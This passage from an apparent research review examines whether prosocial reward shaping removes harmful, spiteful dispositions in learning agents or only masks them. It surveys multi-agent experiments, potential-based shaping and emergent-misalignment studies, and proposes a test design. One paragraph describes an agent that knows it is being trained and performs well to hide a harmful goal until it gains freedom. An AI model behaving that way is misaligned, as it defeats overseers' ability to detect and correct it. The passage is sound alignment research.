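| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 76.1% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 55.6% |

The moral stories made every model more cooperative, but none acted morally throughout. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that a model can understand a moral description and still mostly choose the higher payoff.

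An agent can also have a low morality score for a defensible reason. One that follows the deontological rule and retaliates would score about 50%, because it would cooperate with one opponent and defect against the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to this pattern. But retaliation is harder to defend in these stories. When a company violates its users' privacy because its rival did so first, the users bear the harm, and neither company's payoff includes their losses. A utilitarian reward that adds up only the two players' payoffs would also omit these losses.

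### Defection and active harm

Defecting against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains the agent 1 point and makes the partner lose 3. This shows that the agent will profit at another's expense, but not whether it would give up reward to cause harm. Testing that requires an option that makes both players worse off.

An earlier study contains such an option. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas*, trained simple agents that kept a table of how valuable each move was after each pair of previous moves. Besides the utilitarian and deontological rewards, with a penalty of 5 instead of 3, they tried a kindness reward of 5 for every act of cooperation and an equality reward:

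equality reward = 1 − |own payoff − other's payoff| / (own payoff + other's payoff)

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 4 and the cooperator 1. The equality reward is 1 when both players make the same move and 0.4 when only one defects, so an agent gains by matching its partner, whether they cooperate or defect. After 10,000 rounds, two agents trained on this reward were both defecting in 50% of runs. In longer runs they slowly converged on cooperation, which the equality reward alone doesn't explain because it is the same for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

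Matching protected equality agents from exploitation. Against a selfish learner, they ended up defecting in every run, whereas the selfish learner exploited the utilitarian, deontological and kind agents in every run. The deontological agents could have retaliated without penalty, but their reward did not favor retaliation.

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the study's version of Chicken, an agent can choose to harm its partner. If the partner defects and the agent cooperates, the agent gets 2 points and the partner gets 5. If both defect, each gets 1, so by defecting the agent gives up 1 point to lower the partner's payoff by 4. The table shows the value of each reward for the two choices.

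| Reward | Cooperate: 2 and 5 | Defect: 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 2 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | 7 | 2 |
| Kindness | 5 | 0 |
| Deontological, partner cooperated last round | 0 | −5 |
| Deontological, partner defected last round | 0 | 0 |
| Equality | 0.57 | 1 |

Only the equality reward favors the harmful choice, a case of leveling down in which both players lose. Consistent with this, two equality agents both defected in 40% of runs, while pairs that included a selfish agent did so in at most 25%. However, the players moved at the same time, so an agent might have defected because it expected its partner to cooperate.

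The language-model experiments come close to testing for harm in several places but do not isolate it. The Chicken game that Tennant and colleagues used also lets a player give up 1 point to destroy 4. But against their random opponent, defecting earns 2 points on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so a purely selfish model would defect too. In Lu and colleagues' ultimatum game, a responder that rejects an unequal offer gives up its own share to wipe out the proposer's. The study judged the tuned models by how well they followed the target utility, not by whether they would harm someone. Singh rates choices for harm, but the main score averages that rating with four other qualities.

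The training games in these studies are also short. Singh's work, the closest successor to the language-model experiment, still trains models on a two-action Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas agents in Cleanup must learn how their actions affect others over a thousand steps. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) goes beyond isolated pairs by mixing prosocial and antisocial learners in one population, though the learners were not language models. Some kinds of moral agent in that population steered selfish ones toward cooperation.

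A small change to the Chicken game would give a much cleaner test. The developer could show the tuned model that its partner has already defected, then let it choose either 1 point for itself and 4 for its partner, or nothing for both. A selfish or utilitarian model should choose the first option. The deontological reward gives no guidance if the partner also defected in the previous round, so the choice of a model trained on it would reveal a disposition that its moral training neither rewarded nor penalized.

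## What remains when the shaping reward is removed or the environment changes

A shaped agent that cooperates may have lost its harmful strategy, or it may hold back only while the shaping reward makes harm unprofitable. Three tests help to tell these apart:

- In a *removal test*, the designer takes the shaping reward away and lets the agents keep learning. The result shows whether the environment's own rewards can sustain the new behavior.
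- In a *frozen test*, the designer stops all learning and puts the agents in a changed environment. The result shows how the existing policy responds to situations that training didn't cover.
- In a *retraining test*, the designer trains the agents further and measures how quickly the harm returns, ideally against agents that never learned it.

An agent can keep cooperating after the shaping reward is removed and still fail to cooperate in a new environment. For example, two agents that continue to hunt stags together without the reward might fire at an unfamiliar agent in a game they have never seen.

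### Switching off the planner

Baumann and colleagues tested whether cooperation lasts after shaping rewards are removed in three two-player games. A separate planning agent watched two learners and could raise or lower each one's reward by up to 3 points. It chose these incentives by predicting how they would change each learner's next update and whether that change would raise the pair's total payoff. Each learner had only one adjustable number, which set its probability of cooperating. This probability started at 25%. After 4,000 episodes, the researchers switched the planner off and let the learners continue for another 4,000. The table shows the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs.

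| Game | Never had a planner | With the planner | 4,000 episodes after switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The payoffs predict the last column. The middle column can't, because the planner worked almost perfectly in all three games. Mutual cooperation yields 3 and mutual defection yields 1 in every game, but the games differ in what happens when only one player defects. Let p be the probability that the partner cooperates. The advantage of cooperating is the expected payoff from cooperating minus that from defecting.

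| Game | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Advantage of cooperating | If the partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 2 | 1 − 1.5p | −0.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 0 | 2p − 1 | +1 |

When the planner is removed, each learner's probability of cooperating, p, is close to 1. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating then earns almost a full point more than defecting, so the learners keep cooperating. The planner had already moved them into the basin of attraction of joint hunting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 1 point more whatever the partner does, so cooperation collapses.

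Chicken falls in between. Defecting has the higher payoff as long as p is above 2/3, so full cooperation can't last. But once one player defects often enough, its partner does better by continuing to cooperate. After the switch-off, exploitation of one player by the other returned. The average total payoff was 5.73, which implies that exactly one player defected in about 45% of rounds and both defected in only about 1%. The results varied widely between runs (standard deviation of 29 percentage points), so some pairs may still have been changing when the experiment stopped.

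Some exploitation is also hidden in the Prisoner's Dilemma figures. The average total after the switch-off was 2.60, above the 2 that mutual defection gives, so one player must still have been cooperating with a defector in about 29% of rounds.

The planner's spending would have been a poor guide to whether the learners still needed the planner. While defection was common, the planner mostly rewarded cooperation. Once defection became rare, punishing it cost less than rewarding cooperation, so the planner stopped paying for mutual cooperation and its payments fell toward zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, only the rare fines kept defection from earning more than cooperation.

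Baumann and colleagues also tried a planner that could only move reward from one player to the other, as reward sharing does. This produced mutual cooperation 91.4% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 98.9% in Chicken. In the Stag Hunt, the only one of the three games where the effect would have lasted once the planner was removed, the average was 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 45 points, so some runs evidently failed altogether.

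These learners couldn't react to what their partner had just done. Agents with memory might learn to retaliate while the planner is active, and retaliation could protect cooperation after the planner is gone. Testing this requires a planner that works in longer games, and building one has proved difficult. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022), the planner guided two neural-network agents in the Coins game on a three-by-three grid. Over five runs of 250,000 episodes, the agents became somewhat more cooperative but never reached consistent mutual cooperation. In one run, an agent ended up worse off than if both had taken every coin they could.

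### Shaping that leaves the equilibria alone

One kind of shaping reward never changes which policies are best, so taking it away doesn't change that either. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem promising. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and gives it back when it leaves. Over a whole episode these gains and losses cancel, provided that the final state has a potential of zero. Only the starting state's potential remains:

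shaped return = original return − Φ(starting state)

Removing a potential-based shaping reward changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this for a single agent in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that any other change to the reward, except rescaling it, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

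*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the result to several learners. When the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent's best response is the same with or without the shaping reward. The game's Nash equilibria therefore stay the same, however many agents receive that reward.

Potential-based shaping still affects which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed that a shaped agent learns exactly like an unshaped one that starts with the potentials added to its value estimates, so the potentials act as initial estimates of how good each state is. Poor initial estimates only slow down a single learner that gets enough experience, but they can lead a group of learners to a different equilibrium.

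They demonstrated this in a small game. The first agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 points and a risky route, on which both agents pick an action. They earn 10 points if their actions match and lose 10 if they don't. The researchers trained each kind of agent 100 times.

- Without shaping, 72% of behavior settled on the risky route with matching actions, which is the best equilibrium.
- With potentials that favored matching, this rose to 100%.
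- With potentials that favored mismatching, it fell to 0%. The agents took the safe route instead, because mismatching is not an equilibrium and the shaping couldn't make it one.
- With a plain bonus of 10 for entering the risky route and 30 for mismatching, the agents learned to mismatch. The bonuses turned a loss of 10 into a gain of 30, compared with 20 for matching.

Potential-based shaping leaves a game's equilibria unchanged, which also explains the pattern in Baumann and colleagues' results. Such shaping could help players find joint hunting in the Stag Hunt, and the designer could then remove it safely. It could never resolve a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is the only equilibrium there. A reward that does resolve that game has to change the equilibria, and they change back when the reward is removed. Long games may have cooperative equilibria sustained by the threat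 of retaliation, and shaping could steer agents toward one of those.

Reward sharing and inequity aversion are not potential-based, because the total they add depends on what the agents do along the way. With a social weight of 0.5, an agent in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma receives an extra 1.5 points for cooperating with a cooperator and nothing extra for exploiting one. This difference makes cooperation the better choice. An agent with a guilt weight of 0.05 permanently loses 0.05 points for each step its smoothed reward is one point above everyone else's, or 5 points over 100 steps.

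A designer could build a potential-based version of guilt by setting Φ to −β times the agent's lead. Ignoring discounting, the agent would lose β for each point it pulled ahead, recover β for each point the others caught up, and get back any remainder at the end. This reward would keep the early warning that Hughes and colleagues found so important in Cleanup, and it might help an agent learn sooner that over-harvesting will hurt it later. But it would give an agent no lasting reason to clean the water if the agent earns more by leaving that job to others.

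### When the rewards change size

Designers may also leave the shaping in place while the environment's rewards change. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, trained agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, on Coins with two and four agents, and on a 12-agent version of Harvest. During training, they rescaled every agent's reward in one of four ways. One raised the rewards steadily to about five times their original size, and another let them decay to about 2%. A third multiplied them by 10 and then, in steps, by slightly more. The last made them rise and fall, occasionally almost to zero. The order of the payoffs stayed the same except when the rewards were near zero, so each game remained the same dilemma.

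They compared several ways for agents to influence one another's rewards, with 20 runs each:

- Agents that exchanged tokens of a fixed value cooperated well with constant rewards. When the rewards changed, they held up only in Harvest with steadily rising rewards. In some other cases they did worse than ordinary selfish learners.
- Agents that learned how much to reward one another coped with every change in four-agent Coins but deteriorated elsewhere.
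- Inequity-averse agents, with the weights of α = 5 and β = 0.05 from Hughes and colleagues, never beat selfish learners in either version of Coins.
- Agents using the researchers' own method, DRIVE, were barely affected, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero.

In DRIVE, an agent that is doing better than expected sends its reward to its neighbors. Each neighbor sends back the difference between its own average reward and that reward, and both agents adjust their rewards by the difference. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and the cooperator it exploits, which makes cooperation dominant. Because the adjustment is calculated from the rewards, it scales with them.

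A token with a fixed value does not adjust when the environment's payoffs change. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, the token must be worth at least 1 point to sustain cooperation. If all payoffs become five times larger, it must be worth at least 5. Tennant and colleagues' moral penalty of 3 points is also fixed, so it has the same weakness.

Inequity aversion fails here for a different reason, which is that its guilt weight is too low. In this game, each player gets −1 if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. Without smoothing over time, a guilt weight of 0.05 lowers the defector's payoff only to −0.15, still well above −1. The weight would have to be at least 1/3 to remove the incentive to defect from a cooperator. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change that threshold, so the weight was already too low before any reward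 changed. Hughes and colleagues had tuned it for other games.

A social weight also still works after rescaling, because the term it adds is a multiple of the other agent's reward and grows with it. It can fail when the ratios between rewards change, as in the earlier example where only the gain from defecting doubled. The fixed penalty of 3 would still work in that example. Altmann and colleagues' four schedules change only the scale of the rewards, apart from a tiny constant in one, so they don't test how any of these methods performs when the ratios change.

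Cooperation under DRIVE can also depend heavily on the incentive scheme staying in place. Analyzing the two-player game, the researchers find that a defector that doesn't announce its reward keeps the full payoff from defecting, though they argue that it gains no stable advantage because it misses out on later exchanges. If no agents take part, the original dilemma returns. False replies can also cancel a deserved penalty or impose an undeserved one.

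### Threats that training never corrects

The agents in all of these experiments kept learning, so they could adjust. A frozen policy can produce only the responses it already contains, including ones it never used in training. The clearest example is the case from Macé and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which agents cooperate because each would punish a single defection forever.

Suppose two agents play the usual Prisoner's Dilemma for 1,000 rounds. A defector gains 1 point, then loses 2 points for each round of mutual defection that replaces mutual cooperation, so one round of punishment is enough to deter a patient player. If nobody defects, an agent that would punish for one round and an agent that would punish forever both earn 3 points in every round. Because their scores are identical, training doesn't favor the milder one.

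The difference appears after a mistake. If one agent defects by accident in round 100, each player loses 2 points under the mild response and 1,800 under the harsh one.

Rare accidents during training correct this only weakly. If one episode in 1,000 contains such an accident, endless punishment lowers an agent's average return by less than 2 points per episode, out of about 3,000. Random variation in a more complicated game could easily hide a loss of that size.

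Agents explore, especially early in training, so they will usually have encountered some defection and learned a response to it. As cooperation spreads, they practice that response less often, and later updates might alter it by accident because the same network controls the rest of their behavior. Successful shaping makes this problem worse by removing the defections that would have exposed an excessive response.

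To test how a trained agent responds to provocation, a developer can freeze its policy, replace its cooperative partner with a scripted one that defects exactly once, and measure how much reward the agent destroys afterward. The script can also vary the size of the offense and whether the partner makes amends. Lerer and Peysakhovich's Grim Trigger agents soon stopped cooperating even with each other, which suggests what may happen without such testing.

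An agent that punishes too much in a new game may be repeating an old habit, as Tennant and colleagues' models did when they kept choosing a familiar word after its meaning had changed. The tests of motive described earlier can help show whether it is, because a habit should respond to familiar cues rather than to how much harm the act does.

### Erasing or masking a disposition

A harmful disposition can also persist in an agent that behaves well in every ordinary test. Most of the recent evidence comes from research on *emergent misalignment* in language models, where a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code or bad advice, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers can then train the model back toward good behavior and test whether any of the harmful disposition remains.

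*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the most optimistic result. Training on insecure code made a model misaligned, and fine-tuning it on a small number of correct answers then suppressed the misalignment, even when those answers came from a different subject. Other kinds of misaligned behavior may be harder to correct, according to the paper.

Further training can easily undo good behavior. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared three versions of Qwen language models: before alignment training, after it, and after further fine-tuning on insecure code. Alignment training made a harmful response much less likely, and fine-tuning on the code returned its probability to roughly the original level. The paper concludes that the fine-tuning probably eroded the alignment training rather than creating new harmful behavior. If so, alignment training had suppressed the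 harmful tendency without removing it, though similar probabilities don't prove that the same internal process produced them.

Retraining doesn't always restore a model completely either. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) followed models of three sizes through misalignment and realignment. The original models had an average harmfulness score of 0.07. After realignment, the average was 0.24 for models misaligned by training on code and 0.43 for those trained on trivia. In most cases, models were less harmful after realignment than before it, but the smallest model trained on code was more harmful. Smaller models also reported fewer harmful intentions after realignment but behaved more harmfully than those reports suggested, so self-reports seem insufficient for checking whether a model has changed.

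The strongest evidence for masking comes from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which examined three common ways of preventing or reducing emergent misalignment. All three could appear to succeed under ordinary prompts, but when the prompt contained certain cues, the models showed the same broad misalignment as untreated models. Contexts that resembled the original harmful training data were a particular risk, and it was hard to predict which cues would trigger the misalignment.

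This can be consistent with the quick recovery reported in 2025. A few correct answers may remove most harmful behavior under ordinary prompts but leave some that appears only in particular contexts. A test that uses only ordinary prompts would then miss the remaining behavior. For an agent that learned to harm rivals in a ranked contest, the obvious cue to test would be a visible ranking.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) offers a useful design for the retraining test. Researchers train a model to misbehave, then suppress the behavior by imitation, reinforcement learning or a method meant to make the model unlearn it. They continue training some of these models on up to 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples and check at intervals whether the behavior comes back. They also measure whether the suppression damaged the model's general abilities. The same procedure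 would work for a model that had learned to hurt a rival, although one of the behaviors in the paper, cheating with hints, harms nobody else.

Further training on unrelated material tests how fragile the suppression is, while training that rewards harm again tests how much of the old strategy is still available. If a suppressed agent returns to its old rate of harm after 1 million steps and a similarly skilled newcomer needs 4 million to reach that rate, the suppression probably left part of the strategy intact. The two must be similar in skill because an agent that already knows how to aim the beam will learn to harm others faster for that reason alone.

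These language-model studies show that masking is possible and that ordinary tests can miss it. But they mostly measure harmful answers to a user rather than strategies against another player, so they don't show how often a harmful strategy remains after prosocial reward shaping in a game.

### Do early motives shape final goals?

What the agent learned first may affect whether anything harmful remains. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities. If training is highly *path-dependent*, early experience has a lasting influence on the agent's goals. If it isn't, the final training objective and the network's general learning tendencies determine those goals, regardless of the order of training.

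In the path-dependent scenario, an agent first picks up rough motives that happen to bring reward, such as a motive to harm others in certain circumstances. Some of these motives later combine into a fairly coherent goal. By then the agent knows it is being trained and realizes that scoring well is the best way to protect its goal until it has more freedom. Further shaping would then change its behavior in training without changing its goal. A prosocial reward added at this stage would only hide the spite, so developers would have to prevent spiteful motives from forming in the first place.

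Early prevention would work only if developers could predict which motives a given kind of training produces and what sort of goal those motives will turn into.

Both predictions might fail. The first would fail if networks never develop motives that depend on whether other agents get what they want, even after long training in mixed-motive games. The second is more controversial. Critics, including the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, argue that even if developers could shape an agent's early motives, how these settle into a stable goal would be highly unpredictable. An agent might start with many harmful motives and end up with no desire to harm anyone, or the reverse. Macé and colleagues consider the debate too undeveloped to support a strong conclusion.

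If training is not path-dependent, early spite matters less, and developers should concentrate on the training objective. Macé and colleagues would then reduce the amount of training in which the highest scorer wins. This helps only if the agent adopts something close to the training objective as its own goal and applies it as intended in new situations. It also fails if networks tend to develop hidden goals and only appear to adopt that objective.

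The experiments above give some support to each side. Devlin and Kudenko's agents reached different equilibria because they started with different estimates, and the groups that Willis and colleagues trained seemed to need more reward sharing once they had learned to defect. In both cases history had a lasting effect on behavior, though the agents were too simple to have goals in Macé and colleagues' sense. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by contrast, a little late training undid a lot of earlier damage. *Conditional misalignment* suggests that late training may control ordinary behavior while earlier training still controls behavior in certain contexts. It would therefore be risky to assume that a final round of prosocial training cancels the effects of earlier competitive training.

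### An experiment that joins the tests

Tennant and colleagues came close to testing this directly when they trained a model first on a selfish reward and then on a moral one, but the selfish reward was the model's own payoff, not another player's loss. A fuller experiment would first reward a model for harming another player, then use reward shaping to train that behavior away and check how much of it remains.

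Suppose a developer trains three sets of agents in groups of five, all for the same number of steps:

- The *competitive-first* agents learn Harvest with a relative objective, their own return minus the average of the others', until they regularly use the fining beam. They then switch to a prosocial reward with a social weight of 0.5.
- The *selfish-first* agents learn from their own return before switching to the same prosocial reward.
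- The *always-prosocial* agents receive the prosocial reward throughout.

All three also practice using the beam on rocks that hide apples, so their aim is similar. The prosocial stage continues until all three fine one another at the same low rate. Up to this point, an observer would see no difference between them.

The developer then freezes copies of the agents and moves them to an unfamiliar game. Each agent gathers berries near a stranger who does the same. The berries regrow immediately, so nobody competes for them. Hitting the stranger takes 0.1 points from the agent and 5 from the stranger, and brings the agent no benefit. The stranger can't tell what happened and never returns, so the hit can't deter anyone. The agent can also hit an empty rock, losing the same 0.1 points, or hit a switch that gives the stranger 5 points. The table shows the change in utility for three possible motives,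 including the social weight of −1/4 that the relative objective creates in a group of five.

| Motive | Hit the stranger | Hit the rock | Hit the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, w = −0.25 | +1.15 | −0.1 | −1.35 |
| Selfish, w = 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Prosocial, w = 0.5 | −2.6 | −0.1 | +2.4 |

The agent must lose little by doing harm, or a mildly spiteful agent would refrain to avoid the loss. The harm must also go unobserved, because fear of retaliation can suppress it, as it seems to have done with Abbink and Sadrieh's participants. The rock identifies agents that fire out of habit.

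Frozen networks can't learn what an unfamiliar action does, so for them the beam should look the same as in training. Agents based on language models could read a description of a new action, which would make the test much more demanding. The developer should run the test with and without a scoreboard that ranks the agent against the stranger, because the scoreboard is the cue most likely to revive a competitive disposition.

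If the competitive-first agents hit the stranger more often than the selfish-first agents do, but hit the rock equally often, some effects of the earlier training have survived the prosocial stage. If the difference appears only when the scoreboard is present, the shaping has masked the behavior. More hits on both targets would suggest a habit of firing at any target.

The developer can run the remaining tests on other copies of the same agents. Some copies return to Harvest with only their own reward, which shows whether they still exercise restraint without the prosocial term. Others return to the relative objective, and the developer counts the steps until they fine one another as often as the competitive-first agents once did. If the competitive-first agents relearn this faster than the other two sets, that would be evidence of masking even if no agent had ever hit the stranger.

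The experiment needs many decisions and many separately trained groups. If an agent never hits the stranger in 300 independent opportunities, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Even 300 decisions by one network are weak evidence of what the next training run would produce. A clean result would also apply only to the cues the developer tried, and *Conditional misalignment* found that the cues that matter can be hard to guess.
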